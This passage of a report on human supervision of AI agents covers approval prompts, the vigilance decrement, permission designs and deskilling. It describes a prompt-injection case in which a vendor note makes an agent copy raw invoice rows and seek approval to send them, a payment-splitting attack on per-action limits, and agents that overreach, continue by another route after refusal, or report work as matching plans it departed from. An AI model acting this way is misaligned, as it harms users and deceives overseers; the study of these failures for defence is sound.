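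All 12 participants worked at a large technology firm, and with so few people, none of these effects is estimated precisely. The intervals for time and accuracy include zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. A better trace could still improve accuracy, but speed and confidence do not prove that it has. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were likewise often confident while missing silent defects.

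### How a permitted action completes a forbidden workflow

Magentic-UI's users were judging finished answers. A person who approves an action before it happens has a different difficulty, because the reason to refuse may come from something that happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. One of the documents, a note from a vendor, contains hidden instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

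Nothing in that request looks wrong, since the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file does what the user ruled out, and a reviewer can recognise this only by connecting the attachment with the step that created it and with the original instruction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, which is evident from the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

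Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's restriction, gives the exact tool, file and recipient, and states the combined effect: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge it. The facts come from a monitor that records tool calls and tracks where each file came from. When the agent creates a file *z*′ from inputs *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>k</sub>*, the monitor gives it the ancestry *L* of all of them:

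*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z<sub>k</sub>*)

Renaming or copying the file therefore doesn't hide its origin. But a file of harmless totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent produced a file as well as what data it came from.

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six unsafe and six legitimate, for a total of 960 decisions.

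| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

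Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence at all. They approved more than half of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and about a third with a full log. The benefit of organising the same evidence into a ledger is less certain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are compatible with no effect. When a violation depended on several linked steps, there was no improvement even in the raw numbers, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger.

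However, reviewers took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and they refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. In the payments example, a wrong payment loses €2,000 and a late one loses €20. If reviewers there performed as these volunteers did, approving every payment with the ledger would be worth about €1,900 a day before wages, compared with about €1,100 with the conventional prompt. But reviewers would spend about 3.7 hours a day on approvals instead of 1.8, and would delay 56 correct payments instead of 33.

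That calculation probably overestimates the reviewers' performance. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas only 1 in 200 of the company's payments is wrong. Of the 58 or so payments that reviewers would stop each day, only one or two would be wrong. Reviewers who are nearly always mistaken when they object may stop objecting. The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, too few to reveal much approval fatigue.

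### How far better interfaces can help

These findings may partly reflect crude displays that designers will improve. Hossain and colleagues cut unsafe approvals considerably by showing reviewers facts that the system already had, and many products still show only a description of the next step. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface that lets a user look through a diagram of a long run, with errors marked in red, and start a new branch from an earlier point. One error a user found this way was a command with too many arguments, which the computer itself reports as a failure, but no such message appeared when an agent substituted one fly for a group.

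Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning a few cues that reveal a failure while someone can still act. When an agent in their laboratory classifies a fly's leg movements, the lead researcher first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs. In a walking fly the two lines alternate, so if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and doesn't require reading a log, but it can miss some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate in that case, even though each label belongs to the wrong moment.

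Software could do more of the searching, though *AgentGUI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors in raw traces. Newer tools do better on some tasks. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares an agent's report with its records. It scored 93% at separating faithful reports from unfaithful ones (macro-F1, which gives both groups equal weight), while the same model with a one-line instruction scored about 80%. Such a detector would be valuable to a supervisor who reads only the report, but it checks whether the report is true, so an agent that openly described its one-fly method would pass.

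Finding the decisions that deserve a person's attention is harder. Sun and colleagues tested whether eight current models could find, in real coding sessions, a choice the user later objected to and the evidence for it. Organising the session trace into a graph of related actions helped in most cases, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. An interface that relies on such a model to choose what to show will leave out many decisions its user would have wanted to see.

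The information on a supervisor's screen can only be as complete as the records it comes from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built recognised 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When part of the record was missing, its detection rate for cumulative violations fell from 86% to 64%. The volunteers always saw correct statements of the combined effect, so nobody yet knows how they would have reacted to a wrong one. The green ticks in the earlier study suggest that many would have believed it.

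The more precisely a display can identify a danger, the less it may need a person to act on it. Hossain and colleagues also had their monitor block violations and unclear cases automatically. They tested this with two small open models, each in 120 runs under attack and 120 legitimate runs. The number of attacked runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each agent completed four fewer legitimate runs. If the payments company knows that changed account numbers are dangerous, it can mark them in red for a reviewer, but it can also program the harness to hold those payments until someone has phoned the supplier. A reviewer is most useful for errors that nobody anticipated, but the screen's designer doesn't know what to mark for those.

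## Attention and judgement when approvals are frequent

To catch an error nobody anticipated, a reviewer has to look carefully at requests that are nearly all harmless. Someone who approved every payment at the payments company would have to do this 400 times a day. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before AI agents existed, because radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists also look for things that are rarely there.

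### Why people miss rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch a screen, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and had to report each double step, of which there were twelve in 20 minutes. Some did this for two hours. Mackworth's results, published in 1948, showed that people reported clearly fewer double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, feedback on how well people were doing, or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

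Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, which they began to apply to these tests in the early 1960s, separates two possibilities. A watcher may become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary movement (a loss of sensitivity), or may start to require stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Both lead to more misses, but only a stricter criterion also reduces false alarms. Two papers from 1963 came to opposite conclusions. Klein and Feltmate point out that some watchers may stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

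Mackworth's test resembles watching a dashboard, where a signal can come and go unseen. An approval prompt, like an X-ray image, stays on the screen until someone responds, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats searching such images as a different kind of task. People also do badly at this task when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching artificial images of baggage missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this low-prevalence effect. At the payments company, 0.5% of payments are wrong, half the lowest rate in the 2005 experiment.

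Later eye-tracking work found that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in an image and decide sooner that no target is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also raise fewer false alarms, as would be expected if they used a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

An agent's request for approval implies a recommendation, since the agent would not propose an action, such as a payment, unless its earlier steps had led there. Supervisors may therefore be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when other evidence is against it. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter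 to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as factual mistakes. The low catch rate is consistent with automation bias but doesn't establish it alone, because physicians might miss as many of the same errors in a colleague's draft.

### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. The company says that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue, and cites the figure to explain why it built an automated reviewer.

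It is tempting to read 93% as proof that people approve without looking. But suppose that a share *q* of the requests is harmful, and that the reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *q*(1 − *d*)

and very different reviewers end up in the same place.

| Reviewer | Requests that are harmful | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
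|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Notices a good deal, with some false alarms | 0.5% | 60% | 6% | 94% |
| Refuses at random | Any share | 7% | 7% | 93% |

At the payments company, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.5% of payments. Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one requires knowing which requests were harmful, and Anthropic's figure doesn't include that breakdown.

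Other evidence does suggest that users tire of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt told the user too little. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. These are all reports of damage, so they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

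Approvals are also a poor record of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that turns repeated approvals into standing permission could therefore keep allowing actions that a user approved only because they were tired. Refusing can also seem futile. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary.

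### Three permission designs compared

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission to an AI assistant. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions while it sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and tidied up after the trip. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what those tasks authorised.

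One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Review assisted by a model | User-written rules |
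|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests shown per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and for their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

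Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until an action came up. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In total, they faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through, which left 199 for the participants to judge individually. They approved 133. Private information is the clearest case, because both actions of this kind were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible.

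Participants also didn't always follow the opinions they had stated in advance. Before the simulated day began, they said what an assistant should do in eight similar situations. Those who had answered "never" later received 56 requests for the matching action and approved 24 of them.

It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. Selection affects the last row of the table, since the people most opposed to an action could rule it out and never see the request. But it can't explain the lower share blocked overall, which includes everything the rules stopped. Participants may have felt that a request reaching them under their own rules was already partly vetted, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. All three groups felt highly in control.

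In the model-assisted group, the model allowed eight actions and escalated ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants saw only those ten requests, most of which deserved a refusal, yet they still approved 46% of the overreach. In this experiment, filtering out harmless requests did not visibly improve people's judgement of the rest.

Yan defines overreach strictly, and some of the actions counted as overreach were hardly objectionable. One was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 30 approved the call, as did 37 of the 44 with the model and all 31 rule-writers who received the approval request. Excluding the call raises the shares of overreach blocked to 68%, 60% and about 45%, respectively. The groups stay in the same order, but a low blocking rate partly reflects disagreement with Yan about what an assistant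 may do.

The assignment to groups was not fully random. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone because it had fewer people. The later recruits did not create the result, since the gap between rule-writers and people who approved every action was already 25 points among the 94 valid participants from the first round, though only 16 of those were rule-writers. A larger limitation is that no participant's own money or messages were at stake. People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision, and they might have taken longer if the requests had involved their own bank account. A session of 18 requests is also too short to show much about fatigue.

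### Confidence in code that looks finished

People with the skills to check an agent's work don't necessarily know when to use them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

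Participants readily identified the visible defects, though the researchers give no rate for them. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants found and fixed 28, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was hardly lower in unresolved cases than in resolved ones, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time taken was a better guide to whether a defect had been fixed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on resolved defects and 5.8 on unresolved ones, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

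In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's approved charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to review its own code. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants obtained evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. One participant explained that after the tests and the compulsory check had both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

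More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on the refunds task, so the overall rate of 39% depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on who took part.

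A visible failure also seems to make people more attentive, though not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. Between the two halves of the session, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, but Mackworth's participants also did better when they knew their results.

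### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose the payments company has someone approve every payment, and that this person does as well as the group in Yan's experiment that approved every action. They stop 60% of the wrong payments and, since that group refused 6% of the necessary actions, 6% of the right ones. On a day with 400 payments, 2 of them wrong, the expected numbers are

correct refusals: 2 × 0.60 = 1.2

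false refusals: 398 × 0.06 ≈ 24

About 1 in 21 of this reviewer's refusals is correct, so the reviewer has as much reason to stop objecting as one who used the consent ledger. The false refusal rate would have to fall from 6% to 0.3% for even half of the refusals to be correct.

These rates come from a study with far more bad actions. In Yan's simulated day 39% of the actions were overreach, nearly 80 times the share of wrong payments at the company. If the prevalence research carries over, a reviewer who meets an error once in 200 payments will refuse less of everything. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the consequence. It measures sensitivity as

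*d*′ = *z*(share of bad actions refused) − *z*(share of good actions refused)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For 60% and 6% this gives 0.25 + 1.55, or about 1.8. Now let the reviewer become more reluctant to refuse, with no loss of sensitivity, until only 1% of the right payments get stopped. The share of wrong payments stopped then drops to about 30%.

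| | Refuses readily | Has become reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Right payments refused per day | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong payments stopped per day | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Refusals that are right | 5% | 13% |
| Value per day, before wages | about €1,900 | about €1,100 |

The values use the earlier costs of €2,000 for a wrong payment and €20 for a late one. The change loses the company €800 a day, even though everything the reviewer can observe improves: there are fewer complaints, the work is quicker and a larger share of their objections are correct. The calculation treats the pooled answers of 34 people as if they came from one reviewer and assumes that the bell-curve model fits, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

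Human reviewers do stop real agents from doing harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a reviewer who, in 2026, refused a harmful change that an agent had proposed to public software. It adds that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A reviewer judging a stranger's proposal has less reason to assume it is sound than a supervisor whose own agent has been right all morning, but supervisors catch problems too. To test its automated reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Nobody knows how many similar actions went through, so these cases show that human review can work but not how often it does.

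### Test errors, fewer requests and rotation

If people overlook errors because errors are rare, a company can plant some to make them more common. Airports already do this by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who detect one are told immediately that it was a test, and their scores can lead to retraining. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones.

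In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among slightly distorted Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, which a red circle marked once the student had answered. The other students got their 50 extra displays in a single block, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

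It is less clear that this would work for payments. In the scattered version, the planted displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. To match that, the payments company would have to add about 130 fake wrong payments a day to its 400 real ones, and the reviewer would spend a quarter of the day on fake payments. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for a T or an O, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Fake payments with altered bank details might train a reviewer to check account numbers but not help them catch duplicate invoices, and a company can't plant kinds of error it hasn't thought of.

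Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work on seven remedies. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each image. Using two readers doubles the labour, and studies disagree about whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect.

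Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how well a reviewer detects errors. Whoever plants them knows the right answer, which is missing from the 93% figure. A reviewer who stops 12 of 20 fake wrong payments in a day has a measured detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. After 400 tests over 20 working days, the interval narrows to roughly 5 percentage points either way. The reviewer must not be able to recognise the tests, and the harness must cancel any fake payments the reviewer approves. The score covers only the kinds of error tested, and it may overstate the reviewer's usual detection rate if the tests make errors seem more common.

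Filtering requests before they reach the reviewer can raise the share that are wrong. If a filter passed on only 20 payments a day, including both wrong ones, a reviewer who still refused 60% of wrong payments and 6% of correct ones would produce about one false refusal for each correct one, which would make suspicion worthwhile. But the reviewer cannot stop wrong payments that the filter misses. If the filter flags 80% of the wrong payments, the reviewer's detection rate has to rise from 60% to 75% to stop as many as reviewing everything would. Yan's model-assisted group, whose filter missed nothing, showed no such improvement, though its participants saw too few requests to become tired.

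*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated longer sessions, in which each request made the next approval more likely. It concluded that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The strength of this fatigue was an assumption, and changing it changed which policy performed best. The paper also tested an attack that split one payment into many small ones. The attack always succeeded when the rules applied only to individual payments, because none was large enough to need approval, and never succeeded when the rules also limited the total.

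Some products request approval less often by covering more work in each request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin, for example, stops once to have its plan approved and again to have the finished change reviewed. Deciding once with care may well be better than approving fifty steps carelessly, but as with the plan for the supplier payments, the user has to decide before most of the evidence exists. Other tools let the user extend an approval to the rest of the session, which saves clicks but removes later chances to refuse.

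Rotation has the longest record, at least for people who watch for brief signals. The Royal Air Force shortened its radar operators' shifts after Mackworth's work. How much rotation reduces a team's capacity depends on how the company organises it. The two payments reviewers in the earlier example could handle 30 cases an hour between them. If each rested for half an hour after every half hour of work, they could handle 15, fewer than the 20 that arrive even on a quiet day, and the queue would grow without limit. If they instead paused for 30 seconds every five minutes, they could handle about 27. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, interruptions of that length and frequency markedly reduced the decline.

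A company could also rotate people between reviewing and other work, which would rest them without leaving them idle. None of these measures changes how rare errors are, so a reviewer fresh from a break still has to read 199 correct payments for each wrong one. The volunteers who searched the baggage images missed 30% of the targets even though each image stayed on screen until they answered. Slowing people down doesn't solve the problem either, since the low-prevalence effect persisted when researchers made searchers wait before answering.

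## How supervision changes the supervisor and the agent

The calculations so far do not account for how the reviewer and the agent change over time. Over months, a person who only supervises gets less practice at the work. Within a single run, the agent takes in new results and corrections and may drift away from what the person approved. From one run to the next, the person's approvals can alter what the agent does, through training, stored notes or wider permissions. These processes need different remedies, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

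### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how supervisors of industrial plants lose practice. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that watching doesn't maintain. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the supervisors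 of the day could still draw on their experience of running plants by hand, which later generations would not have.

Watching is difficult even for a person who stays attentive. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, since it is then unclear what standard the person should apply.

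That claim is too strong for work that is easier to check than to do. An accountant can phone a supplier and compare account numbers, no matter how fast the agent works. The claim fits the fruit-fly analysis better, where the answer fell within the tolerance and only someone who knew the correct method could see what was wrong with it.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because operators so rarely need to intervene. Some operators look for practice themselves. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

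### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Bainbridge distinguished an operator's skill from their knowledge of what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, a person's grasp of what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. People can lose situation awareness in an afternoon even if they keep their skills.

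In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to make decisions. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, showing a supervisor more of an agent's trace may not help much while the supervisor has nothing to decide.

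More automation may also make failures harder to handle. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. They had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, ranking systems by how much of a task they took over. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance after a failure (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). These drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to help select the action. An agent that pays suppliers goes further, because it also carries out the action.

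Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews ran test procedures with the support of a computer system that had one manual version and three automated ones. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of failures, and it improved their situation awareness by the study's measure.

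Wickens and colleagues object that their prediction concerns failures of the automation, whereas in this study a plant valve failed to close and the system supporting the crews kept working. They also point out that the awareness test had operators identify the important readings, not report their current values, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. In their own ratings, operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Their doubts also rest on an argument they made in an earlier exchange, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce from experiments how people will perform in them.

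Whether automation helps an agent's supervisor depends largely on what fails. If the bank's website goes down while the payments agent works properly, the supervisor is in the same position as the nuclear crews, and automation may well help. The meta-analysis is more relevant when the agent itself has paid the wrong account, though the experiments it covers tested much simpler systems.

### Doctors who sometimes work without AI

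Laboratory experiments are too short to show how skill changes over months, but there is some evidence from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

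Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

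| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but they kept almost none of the gain afterwards in the analysis that accounted for differences between individual doctors.

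Something other than lost skill may explain the Polish decline. The clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) suggested that the extra workload could be responsible. The Polish doctors also found adenomas less often with AI than before they had it. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, a change in workload or patients explains it more easily than a loss of skill, which the tool should have offset. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had initially been highest, as would happen if those high rates were partly luck.

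The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. For the six experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. These six had also stopped using AI by then, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

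In a letter published under the same title as that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be redirecting their skills. A doctor who relies on the tool to spot polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall or to decide what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. The letter's argument offers little reassurance about people who supervise agents, because most of their job is recognising when the agent is wrong.

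### What developers check and what they take on trust

The best evidence on the habits of people who supervise software agents comes from interviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers supervised the agent mostly before and after a run. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden operations, drafted plans with the agent and divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent at work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. How closely they reviewed the code depended on the project. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would base decisions on that developer's knowledge of the code. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

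Several developers found the agent's code hard to review because they had not written it. One spent quite a bit of time working out where to make a change as small as a font size. This developer knew the program less well, though had not necessarily become a worse programmer, and a supervisor needs knowledge of the program to diagnose a fault quickly.

To save time, some of the developers judged the work by the agent's plan as well as by tests, and others skimmed the changes and summaries for anything odd. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, however, that agents' reports tend to resemble the plan even when the work departed from it. The developers also trusted agents more in areas they knew less about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two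 agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

The interviews cover small tasks at well-funded companies and rely on what developers remembered and chose to share. They can't show how many errors developers missed because of these shortcuts.

### When the agent changes course

An agent's behaviour can change during a run even though the model stays the same, because every result and correction is added to the material the model works from. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after half an hour or an hour, an agent "starts doing random things". Another described an agent that made an important technical decision and, hours later, a conflicting one elsewhere in the project.

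The supervisor's corrections contribute to this. When a developer asks for a fix, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. One developer had stopped redirecting agents mid-task, because an agent that had gone wrong "doesn't get back on track", and preferred to rewrite the prompt and start over.

Suppose the payments supervisor tells the agent at ten that one supplier's invoices may differ from the order by up to 5%. If the agent is applying this allowance to every supplier by eleven, it is following a rule that nobody approved. Starting a new run with the original instructions would fix this, but it would not restore the skills of a supervisor who has lost practice. The developers' accounts show that agents can drift in this way, but 17 interviews from mid-2025 are weak evidence of how often current agents do.

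### When approvals shape later behaviour

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose a longer loop that connects the supervisor's decline to the agent's training. They argue that extended use of agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, so people approve more work without proper review. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by measures such as the number of tasks completed and how often users object. If a careless approval counts as a success, training will favour whatever people approve easily, such as confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. Such output makes careful review less likely, and the cycle repeats. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval is a poor measure of whether the work is correct.

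The caption to their diagram calls the loop "potential", and only some of its links have evidence behind them.

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens people's skills | Mixed: a decline in Poland, none detected in Norway |
| People approve faulty or harmful work | Measured in several experiments with simulated or planted errors |
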